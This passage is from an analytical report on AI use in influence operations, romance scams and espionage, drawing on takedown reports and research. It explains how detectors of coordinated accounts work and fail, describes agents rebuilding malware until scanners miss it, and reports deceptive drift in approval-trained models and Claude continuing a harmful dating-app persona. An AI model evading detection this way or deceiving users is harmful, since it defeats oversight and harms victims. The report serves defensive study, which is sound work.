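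The operation used ChatGPT mostly to write posts that linked to the website. It also used ChatGPT to write replies to real Substack users and make logos for about a dozen Telegram channels. The website's articles and country reports did not come from OpenAI's models. Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

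In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt considers this infrastructure more important than the small audience. She writes for the Council on Foreign Relations, and at least three of the institute's supposed affiliates were current or former experts there who had never heard of the institute. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. Copied articles and invented papers can make an institute look established to someone who checks briefly, but they can't introduce it to an editor. A few real people in Israel may have done that by submitting articles and attending conferences, though OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators.

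Claims of outside support can mislead investigators too. In 2024, OpenAI rated an operation it called Stop News as Category Three, largely because British websites appeared to have "information partnerships" with it. Later research by the French agency VIGINUM and others indicated that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two.

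By then, the same operators were using ChatGPT to write video scripts and prompts for other companies' video models. Their YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared or cited the videos elsewhere. Their main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had received more than four retweets.

### Is reach the bottleneck?

These cases suggest that an operation's reach depended more on who carried its content than on how much of it a model produced:

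| Operation | Main route | What the model did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News | Its own sites and video channels, with false partnerships | Articles, scripts and video prompts | Two |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media | Batches of comments | Two |
| Burke Institute | False institute with other people's names | Promotional posts, replies and logos | Low Three |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Real publications | Improved articles and helped with pitches | Four |
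| Dark Clark | Deceived schools, press coverage and circulating fakes | Mostly internal reports, with some fake documents and scripts | Five |

OpenAI also found that, among the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The Kenyan and data-centre campaigns fit this pattern, as they produced many posts but reached few people.

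Part of the pattern follows from how investigators measure reach. If they use the Breakout Scale, an operation that gets into the mainstream press by definition rates higher than one that stays on social media. The scale would miss a network that quietly dominated 50 parents' groups. The operators also differed in ways unrelated to the route they used. Dark Clark's operators could pay salaries and apparently knew the region well, so they might have done better than Stop News's operators even if they had used false accounts.

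High-reach cases are also rare, and investigators see only some of them. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that the operators' updates to their bosses revealed details about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators had written these updates without ChatGPT, OpenAI might never have connected the school hoax to them. OpenAI would also not know about a successful campaign that relied entirely on an open-weight model for distribution, and a single such case could change the conclusion.

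Even so, distribution seems to be the usual bottleneck in influence operations, and people have so far supplied most of the reach. Delegating distribution decisions to an AI agent does not necessarily remove that bottleneck. The for-hire network delegated many of them and still had no viral content. It may have lacked an audience with a reason to trust it, and better decisions about when to click "like" would not have created one.

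Hackers and fraudsters face this limit less often because they can contact victims directly and don't need anyone to pass the message on. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had workflows that registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. People stepped in mostly to refine the workflows. The group also exploited guests' trust in hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic found that the group had compromised at least three companies that run these networks, so that it could deliver malware to guests who connected.

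### An agent that pitches and recruits

The strongest reason to doubt that people will keep doing the work of getting content in front of audiences is that much of it is correspondence. The seven Iranian journalists existed only as names on articles and emails. Mia Clark managed employees who apparently never discovered that she was invented. An agent that can research an outlet, write to its editor and answer questions over several weeks could do much of either job. The espionage group's phishing shows that agents can already run email campaigns with little supervision, though getting someone to click a link is easier than persuading an editor to publish a stranger.

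The most valuable decision to delegate would probably be whom to approach. Bogus Bylines placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets over 15 months. If an agent found ten times as many suitable outlets and placed as many articles in each, the total would approach 1,000 in the same period. An operator who doesn't know the local media would gain most. In Tarnbridge, the consultant already knows the only newspaper, so an agent would save him little more than the time it takes to write an email.

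However, the acceptance rate would probably fall. Editors who receive ten times as many fluent pitches will stop treating fluency as a sign of a real writer and may ask for a video call or a reference. More bylines also give investigators more chances to find one fake and trace the others. And a given audience trusts a limited number of outlets, so extra articles would eventually go to places with few readers.

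Hiring people is harder to scale because the operator still has to provide the money. Leaked documents describe how much Politology relied on people. More than 60 Russian operatives recruited journalists, paid local media to publish stories and worked with politicians, according to an investigation by Forbidden Stories and its partners that Lautman summarises. The network already uses AI. Researchers found that it paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, with invoices connected to the man who coordinated its work in the Central African Republic. An agent might let Politology manage the same contacts with fewer staff, but Politology would still have to pay the bribes.

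An agent could help much more if the actor has money but no network. Such an actor now has to find people who speak the language, know the editors and will keep quiet about who pays them. If an agent could play Mia Clark, the only people on the ground might be employees who believed the job was genuine, did honest research and had nothing to confess. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an agent can keep up such a role for months without a person correcting it, which is one of the more important gaps in the evidence.

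### From reach to influence

Even an operation that reaches many people may not change their minds. In experiments by Goldstein, Wack and their colleagues, reading propaganda made people more likely to agree with its claims. The 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions in ordinary life. These results are compatible because the experimenters recruited people to read the propaganda. If an article persuades 5% of its readers but only 1% of voters read it, it persuades five in every 10,000 voters. The number is lower still if most readers already agreed.

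A single influential reader can partly make up for a small audience, as the member of the European Parliament who commented on the Peruvian schools may have done. Official denials are harder to interpret because they indicate that a government took a rumour seriously, but also tell people that it is false. Some people will hear the correction without having heard the rumour. Category Five includes both politicians who believe a false story and those who respond to it sensibly.

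Some false claims also need to be believed only briefly. A resident of La Paz who hears that the water is about to be cut off may fill every container in the house that afternoon, even if the government denies the claim that evening. The decision about when to release such a claim may matter more than the number of accounts that share it. The fake recording appeared while protesters were already in the streets, but no published account attributes that timing to a model.

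## Avoiding detection

The Tarnbridge consultant must keep residents from learning that a bus manufacturer is paying him and that he is both the retired driver and the worried mother. Hackers have similar secrets, and they also have to stop security products from recognising their malicious software. An operator can keep one of these secrets and lose another. Forum members who work out that the driver is fake still won't know about the manufacturer, and a hacker whose software gets past every scanner may reveal his identity by renting a server under an old alias.

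Investigators use different evidence for each secret, and a model weakens some of it much more than the rest:

| What the operator hides | Evidence against it | What a model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the operation | Shared hosting, domain registrations, payments, careless remarks | Little, because these records exist however good the text is |
| That one operator runs many accounts | Repeated text | A lot, because it can word every post differently |
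| That one operator runs many accounts | Synchronised behaviour | Something, if it also decides when accounts act |
| That software is malicious | Signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware | A lot, because it can rewrite the code |

### Who is behind it

Shared hosting let Anthropic connect the French agency's 70 or so news sites to a single account, although they looked like independent local newsrooms, each with its own journalists. The agency had also registered the domains within ten weeks of each other. On 11 September 2025, its sites published articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The operators had changed the tone for different regions, but Anthropic calls the articles "almost identical", so the case doesn't show whether timing alone would have exposed a network with more varied text. The hosting is stronger evidence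 because it would have connected the sites whatever they published.

Using a company's model can also create new evidence. Three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but their staff then told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their jobs were. Operators who delegate decisions may continue to have this problem, because an agent can't choose well unless somebody tells it what the operation is for. They can reduce the risk by running an open-weight model themselves or, to some extent, by splitting the work between providers. Other operators conceal their identity by using somebody else's account. One hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

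Agents that break into computers leave another new kind of trace. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that ask an intruder for information before handing over an apparently valuable password. One service, for example, asks for a written explanation of each request. Different models word such texts differently, so software can compare them with samples from known models. Combining this comparison with the names agents gave when asked which model they were identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model.

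The method identifies a model, not a person, and it needs samples from every candidate model. A victim could still use it to find out which developer to ask for account records, but no developer has these records if the attacker runs an open-weight model.

### Accounts that work together

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts belong to a real campaign, so they can't easily measure how many a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) addressed this by adding invented campaigns to real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, many of them covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5 to 20 invented channels, and a model wrote all their posts, mixing ordinary ones with a fictional story. The researchers posted none of this on Telegram.

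A detector that looked for identical text found copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but did no better than guessing once each channel told the story in its own words. A detector of synchronised posting failed in the same way when the channels stopped posting together. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, ranking the channels of every loud campaign above almost all ordinary ones, even when half the campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

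The detector had trouble with quiet campaigns. In the hardest case, the channels mentioned a vague rumour a quarter as often, each in its own voice. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch 80% of a campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels for loud campaigns, but 16.6% for the hardest quiet one. At that rate, a platform with ten campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones would catch eight of the ten and wrongly accuse about 32 of the others.

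The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same few sources resemble a campaign even if nobody coordinates them. A platform that tries hard to catch quiet campaigns could therefore end up suspending particular political communities.

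Real operations could be harder to find than the test channels, which had only two weeks of posts, because they often use accounts with a long history. Campaigns may also stand out less as more people write with AI and ordinary channels become more alike. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram where a model wrote for the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. By their measure, the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones. This is an extreme case, because one model wrote for every channel.

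AI-run accounts are easier to detect from many posts than from one. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, trained detectors on the results, and tested the detectors on AI-run Twitter accounts that other researchers had found. Given one post by a bot and one by a person, the best detector rated the bot's post more likely to be AI-generated 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rose to about 97% with 20 posts per account and 99% with whole accounts. An account that has to post regularly to gain trust therefore becomes easier to detect.

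Those percentages are probably too high for current operations. The Twitter bots were easy to find in the first place because they had posted messages that revealed their use of AI. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that text from larger models was harder to detect. A detector that relies on text alone can also fail suddenly. *CSC* (2026) describes a test in which replacing bots' posts with similar human ones cut the share of bots that a text-based detector caught from 100% to 60%.

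Other researchers ignore the wording of posts and study what accounts do. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) turned each account's history into a string of symbols for posts, replies, shares and pauses. They split the string at each long break and measured how much behaviour changed from one session to the next. People's behaviour changed moderately. Some bots hardly changed, which fits Olejnik's suggestion about overly steady personas. Others changed abruptly, perhaps because their owners had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways.

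Across 32 real influence campaigns, this method caught 88% of the inauthentic accounts, and 89% of the accounts it flagged were inauthentic. The best of three older methods, which looked for synchronised activity, caught 95%, but only 64% of the accounts it flagged were inauthentic. But on a botnet that used ChatGPT, two of the older methods did better than the new one, because those bots shared the same posts and were active at unusual hours.

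Half of the accounts in these tests were inauthentic, a far higher share than on a real platform. The results imply that the new method wrongly flags about 11% of genuine accounts. If one account in 100 were inauthentic, only about one in 13 flagged accounts would actually be inauthentic. A platform could use the method to decide which accounts to investigate, but it makes too many errors to suspend accounts automatically. The data is from Twitter before it became X, so most of the campaigns probably made little use of language models.

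On networks built for AI agents, accounts are openly automated, so investigators look for apparently separate agents that share an operator. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents on the agent network Moltbook for signs such as identical posts and matching hours of activity, and found at least one sign in 13.7% of them. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) used other signs and flagged 66% of 174,458 agents. A manual check of 200 flagged agents agreed with the label in 94% of cases, but checking only flagged agents can't show how many the method missed. The gap between the two estimates shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of signs and cut-offs.

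A lack of outside engagement is hard to hide with better writing. OpenAI describes a Chinese-origin network whose posts often had no replies or reposts except from its own accounts. To hide that pattern, the operators would have needed real readers, so they would still have faced the distribution problem.

### A toolkit that rebuilt itself

Antivirus products have long recognised malware partly by signature. A security company finds a malicious program, extracts a distinctive pattern from it and sends the pattern to its customers, whose computers then block the program. The attacker has to write a new version, which may take skilled staff several weeks. Even defenders who can't keep an attacker out for good can force the attacker to repeat that work before each return.

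According to Anthropic, the Russian espionage group had monitoring agents check whether known security products detected its malware. If one did, agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The new version then went to servers from which the group could use it against victims.

Using agents to replace blocked malware differs in kind from using them to reword a propaganda post, because the agents take over the response to defenders. As a hypothetical example, suppose each new version of a group's malware works for ten days before security companies block it. If people need 20 days to replace it, the group has working malware a third of the time. If agents need one day, that rises to 91%.

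Defenders also gain less from working faster when attackers use agents. If defenders block each version after two days instead of ten, the group that rebuilds by hand has working malware only 9% of the time, down from 33%. The group with agents still has it 67% of the time, because replacing a detected version takes a day of computing instead of weeks of skilled work.

Anthropic claims only that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. It published no figures on how long the rebuilding took or how long each new version lasted. The warning mainly concerns static detection, which examines what a program looks like. Products that watch what programs do are less exposed to repeated rewriting, because a program that steals passwords still has to read them, however often agents change its code.

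The rebuilding also did not keep the group's operations secret. Microsoft (2026) had been observing the group's hotel Wi-Fi campaign since early May and attributed it to part of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group to which public reports also link Anthropic's case. The campaign redirected hotel guests' internet traffic, and part of it relied on web addresses that imitated Microsoft's services. New malware would not have hidden the redirection or the addresses.

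Other attackers have tried similar things with less success. In June 2025, Google found an experimental program that tried to alter its own code using Google's Gemini model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists several more uses of AI to disguise malware but calls them "often experimental". In one program aimed at Ukrainian organisations, a model had added harmless filler code to obscure the malicious part, along with comments explaining that the filler was never used. Google also found that AI had not given influence operations any breakthrough capabilities.

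A propagandist would find it harder to build such a feedback loop. Hackers can test their malware against security products before using it and see whether it gets caught. A platform's detection system is private, so propagandists mostly learn about it by risking real accounts. A suspension may come weeks after the mistake that caused it, with no explanation. An agent that has to guess why it lost an account will improve much more slowly than one that can rerun the same test within minutes.

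### How evasion multiplies the other stages

Evasion adds to harm only by letting an operation last longer. If the consultant's accounts survive another week, they have another week to post and change people's minds about the tram. If an operation does about the same harm every week, one that lasts twice as long does about twice the harm.

Suppose that defenders have the same chance *p* of finding and stopping an operation each week. It will then last 1/*p* weeks on average:

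| Weekly chance of detection | Average lifetime | Chance of surviving 12 weeks | Average number of weeks active after week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 weeks | 7% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 20 weeks | 54% | 10.8 |

Cutting the weekly chance of detection from 20% to 5% makes the operation last four times as long, so it does four times the harm. The difference is much greater for an operation that needs time to build trust. If a persona has no influence until it has belonged to a group for 12 weeks, only the last column counts, and the lower detection rate gives the operator about 31 times as many useful weeks. A model that helps with evasion would therefore make the most difference to slow operations, such as befriending parliamentary aides or building up a research centre's reputation.

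Assuming a constant rate of detection probably understates the risk to old accounts, because every post gives a detector more evidence. Detection also doesn't always end an operation. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects him to open more. When an operator can return within days, the time until detection matters less than the effort of returning, which the Russian group's agents reduced.

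Lasting longer adds no harm if nobody reads an operation's posts, and it adds less if the operator avoids detection by posting less. A campaign that posts a quarter as often and lasts four times as long publishes the same number of posts in total. Letting an agent decide when to go quiet therefore helps the operator only if the campaign's lifespan grows by a larger factor than its posting rate falls, or if the extra time lets its personas win trust that more posts could not.

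## Adapting to people and to results

A parent in one of the Tarnbridge groups writes back to the retired driver and asks which depot he worked at. The consultant has to decide how to answer, and if she keeps writing, he has to decide again every evening for weeks. Later he counts which letters drew replies and shifts his effort from cyclists to parents. He adapts to one person when he answers the parent, and to the results of a whole campaign when he changes his audience. To answer the parent, a model needs little more than her last message and a memory of the earlier ones. To redirect the campaign, it needs data on what many people did after reading the letters, which is much harder to get.

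### Who does the talking in a romance scam

Some fraudsters depend on long conversations far more than propagandists do. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes how crime syndicates in Southeast Asia divide this work. It draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

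The scam has three stages: mass messages to find promising targets (the hook), a long friendship (the line) and the extraction of money (the sinker). In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% were managers, who handled the sinker, strategy, money laundering and technology.

If working hours are roughly proportional to staff numbers, the labour formula gives a maximum speed-up of 7.7 (1 / 0.13) from delegating both conversational phases. The actual maximum may be higher, because some managers spend their time supervising people whom a model would replace. But the 87% figure comes from a single division, and other syndicates may divide the work differently.

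From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply or a translation, and also used it to polish their own writing. None of the insiders described a model handling the whole friendship without human help. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. That obstacle shrinks as models get cheaper.

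The syndicates reserved the sinker for their most skilled people, because one mistake there could waste weeks of work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar mix of people and automation in a scam that very likely came from Cambodia and targeted young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted people who clicked on an advertisement. On Telegram, they received both human and automated replies, and a "mentor" then pressed them for payments with messages that ChatGPT wrote or translated. ChatGPT also produced daily reports listing each victim and the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end, which the scammers calculated themselves.

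### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both strangers were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent kept summaries of earlier chats. It could also restart a chat that had gone quiet, so it decided when to write as well as what to say. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

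The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called the conversation "almost addictive". Volunteers also trusted the agent more overall, though the difference on two of the individual trust scales could be due to chance.

The human partners were a weak comparison. They worked at a university and had six hours of training, while real scam workers have months of practice and bosses who threaten them over missed quotas. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so the apps may explain part of the gap. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the study skipped the early stage when most real targets stop answering. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

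The experiment is stronger evidence that a model can keep up a persona. The agent once forgot a volunteer's name and once introduced itself again, but a simple excuse was enough to smooth this over. Olejnik's personas had to last only a single reply. The agent's had to last a week, which is still far short of the months for which Mia Clark, the invented head of the Russian research centre, managed her staff. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but some volunteers may have noticed oddities all along and had no reason to act on them.

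### What makes a conversation persuasive

Changing someone's political views is a different task from winning their affection. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of it. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

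A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. These results are the best evidence that a model is more persuasive when it can respond to the person.

Knowing facts about the person added very little. The researchers tried three methods, ranging from telling the model the participant's views and reasons to training a second model to pick each reply using personal data. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Microtargeting therefore seems to add about as little in live conversation as Hackenburg and Margetts found it added in written messages. However, even the models without personal data could read and respond to what participants typed, so the finding applies only to profiles prepared in advance, and adapting to what a person says during the conversation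 may still help.

Information mattered much more. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners value, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's morals, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra shift of about 0.3 points.

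The extra claims were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of saying more, because telling one model to make things up led to more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was estimated to shift opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

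### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled and professional persuaders. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
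|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even with this help, none of them beat it reliably. The AI also influenced behaviour more than people did. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about seven pence.

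The AI's advantage in changing opinions depended on speed and length. It wrote replies of 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In a covert operation, a persona posing as a worried mother would give itself away by answering in one second with 300 words of statistics. To seem human, it has to give up the fast, detailed answers that put the AI ahead of the experts. The operator still gets roughly the skill of a champion debater in every conversation, at almost no cost, which is a large gain over the troll-farm workers of 2016. A chatbot that admits to being an AI but hides who pays for it would keep the full advantage.

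### Votes and fading effects

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI models changed people's views of candidates in real elections. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters by less than two. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around ten points. Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. The study measured what people said about the candidates, which is easier to change than how they vote.

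Shifts like these fade. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Among the 2,782 participants in the 2026 study's follow-up after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also vanished about four and a half months later.

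Because the persuasive effect fades, a propagandist who wants to influence an election would have to hold the conversations shortly before it or keep returning to the same people. Repeat conversations are tedious for a person but easy for an agent, which gives the propagandist more reason to delegate them. It is less clear whether a fifth conversation on the same subject adds much to the effect of the first four.

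The bigger doubt is whether people would talk for long enough. The researchers paid their participants, and conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. Few parents in Tarnbridge would talk to a stranger about trams for that long without being paid.

In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for it. They had AI-run accounts argue with users of ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum from which Olejnik took his posts. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. A draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones.

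Neither the users nor the moderators had consented, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. After the moderators exposed the experiment, the researchers decided not to publish it. Its result is also weak evidence. The researchers compared the AI comments with comments from whoever happened to reply, instead of assigning people to the same posts. They measured persuasion by an award that users give to comments that changed their view, and some users may give it out of politeness. Some of the users may also have been bots.

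### Conversations in real operations

Anthropic describes three operations in which Claude helped to hold live conversations, with very different amounts left to the model.

A person stayed in charge of the attempt to recruit informants on Uyghur units in Syria. The operator, who knew no Arabic, had Claude draft messages in Syrian dialect, translate the answers as they arrived and advise on what to write next. Claude also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. It refused requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. The messages offered payment for reports on the units, but Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted. Claude helped mainly with language. Without a model, the operator would have needed an Arabic speaker willing to take part.

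The network that Anthropic connects to the Mojahedin-e Khalq used its shared agent more actively, to impersonate a real Iranian activist. Its operators had the agent read about 8,400 of the man's Telegram posts, told it that it was now him, and used it for political conversations with his contacts, who did not realise this as far as Anthropic knows. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

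Impersonating someone's friend makes it easier to get a reply, which is the main obstacle to most conversational persuasion. It can also cause harm that opinion scales don't measure. A single convincing impersonation of a trusted activist could lead someone in Iran to reveal things that put them at risk, even if it doesn't change anyone's politics.

The third case was by far the largest. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised real people but showed users about three AI personas for every human. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude spoke through more than 4,700 personas to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. If each person wrote one message a minute for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to send that many.

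Claude decided what the personas said next, without supervision, but the studio's instructions fixed the stages each conversation had to pass through. Hired workers took the video calls and followed users on social media, which made the apps look genuine. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

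### The feedback loop

To adapt a whole campaign, the operator publishes something, measures the response, compares it with the response to something else, changes the message, audience or tactic, and publishes again. To run this loop, a model needs enough trials and a measurable signal tied to what the operator really wants.

Clicks and payments are easy signals to use because the operator gets the data within hours, but a change of mind is a poor signal because nobody records it unless somebody asks. The Tarnbridge consultant can count replies, but he can't see how many readers who didn't reply now prefer buses.

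The number of trials matters because a better message can easily look worse by chance. A common rule of thumb in statistics gives the number of people who have to see each of two versions:

people per version ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average response rate and *d* is the difference between the versions. With that many people, a test has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

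| What the operator compares | Rates for the two versions | People needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on a fraudulent email | 5% and 10% | about 440 |
| Replies to a letter | 2% and 3% | about 3,900 |
| Support for a candidate | 50% and 51% | about 40,000 |

A fraudster can learn what works from a few hundred emails, but the consultant would need 7,800 readers to compare two letters, and Tarnbridge may not have that many parents. Most of the influence operations in takedown reports drew only a handful of likes, which gives an agent almost nothing from which to learn how to reach more people.

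Even a precise signal can mislead an agent if it correlates weakly with the effect the agent wants. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a letter and keeps the one with the most likes. If likes and persuasive effect both follow a normal distribution, the chosen letter will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in likes. Its expected advantage in persuasion is 1.9 standard deviations times the correlation between the two. That is 1.7 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, but only 0.2 if it is 0.1, in which case the agent has mostly learned how to get likes.

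The text of a post can have little to do with how many views it gets. OpenAI describes a batch of AI-generated posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none, probably mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. An agent that compared only the texts would have drawn the wrong lesson.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built a loop that met all three conditions. They trained one model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. A persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-weight Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.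 Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

An operator could therefore get a persuasive model without a developer's safeguards, but would need similar data. The researchers had it because paid participants rated their own opinions before and after each conversation, which an operator using a covert persona can't ask strangers to do.

### When approval is the goal

A model trained on what audiences like may learn to deceive them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the message they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the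 audience's comments.

With the second version, Qwen's share of wins against its untrained self on social media rose to 57.5%, where 50% would mean no improvement. Other gains were mostly smaller. Another model then checked the messages for harmful content:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
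| Populist campaign language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| False claims in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 189% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Llama's posts became more accurate in the same test. The falsehoods could be small, as in a post about a bombing in Pakistan where the trained model reported 80 deaths and the source gave at least 78.

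The main limitation is that the audiences were simulated, and a model playing a voter may respond to different things than a real voter would. El and Zou tested this with people only for Llama's sales messages. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so at least some of what it had learned also worked on humans.

Training for results has also produced deception in negotiations. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that agents trained only to get a good deal became deceptive without any reward for deceiving. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short round of training on outcomes made no statistically clear difference to how often a model lied, and a different kind of training, which rewarded honest outcomes, made it lie less.

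All of these experiments changed the model itself. An operator's agent would more likely read last week's figures and rewrite its plan without any retraining. It isn't clear that the same drift would occur then. If it did, a propagandist who already publishes lies might not mind, but a client who had ordered a defensible campaign for buses could end up with one that cites invented tram accidents, which nobody had asked for.

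### Whether a model has closed the loop

None of the influence, surveillance or scam cases that Anthropic describes, and none of the OpenAI cases discussed so far, shows a model reading a campaign's results and changing the campaign without human help. The clearest example of results automatically driving the next step is still the Russian espionage group's rebuilding of its malware.

Several operations had parts of a feedback loop. The Turkish firm's dashboards for Malaysia counted likes and views for each target, but the firm's own fake accounts generated that activity, so an agent that learned from those figures would have learned about its own bots. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator scored radio employees' articles against criteria that Claude had helped to write, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. This was adaptation to results, with a person making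 the final decision. But the criteria gave weight to politics, so the scores were a poor measure of whether listeners believed the broadcasts.

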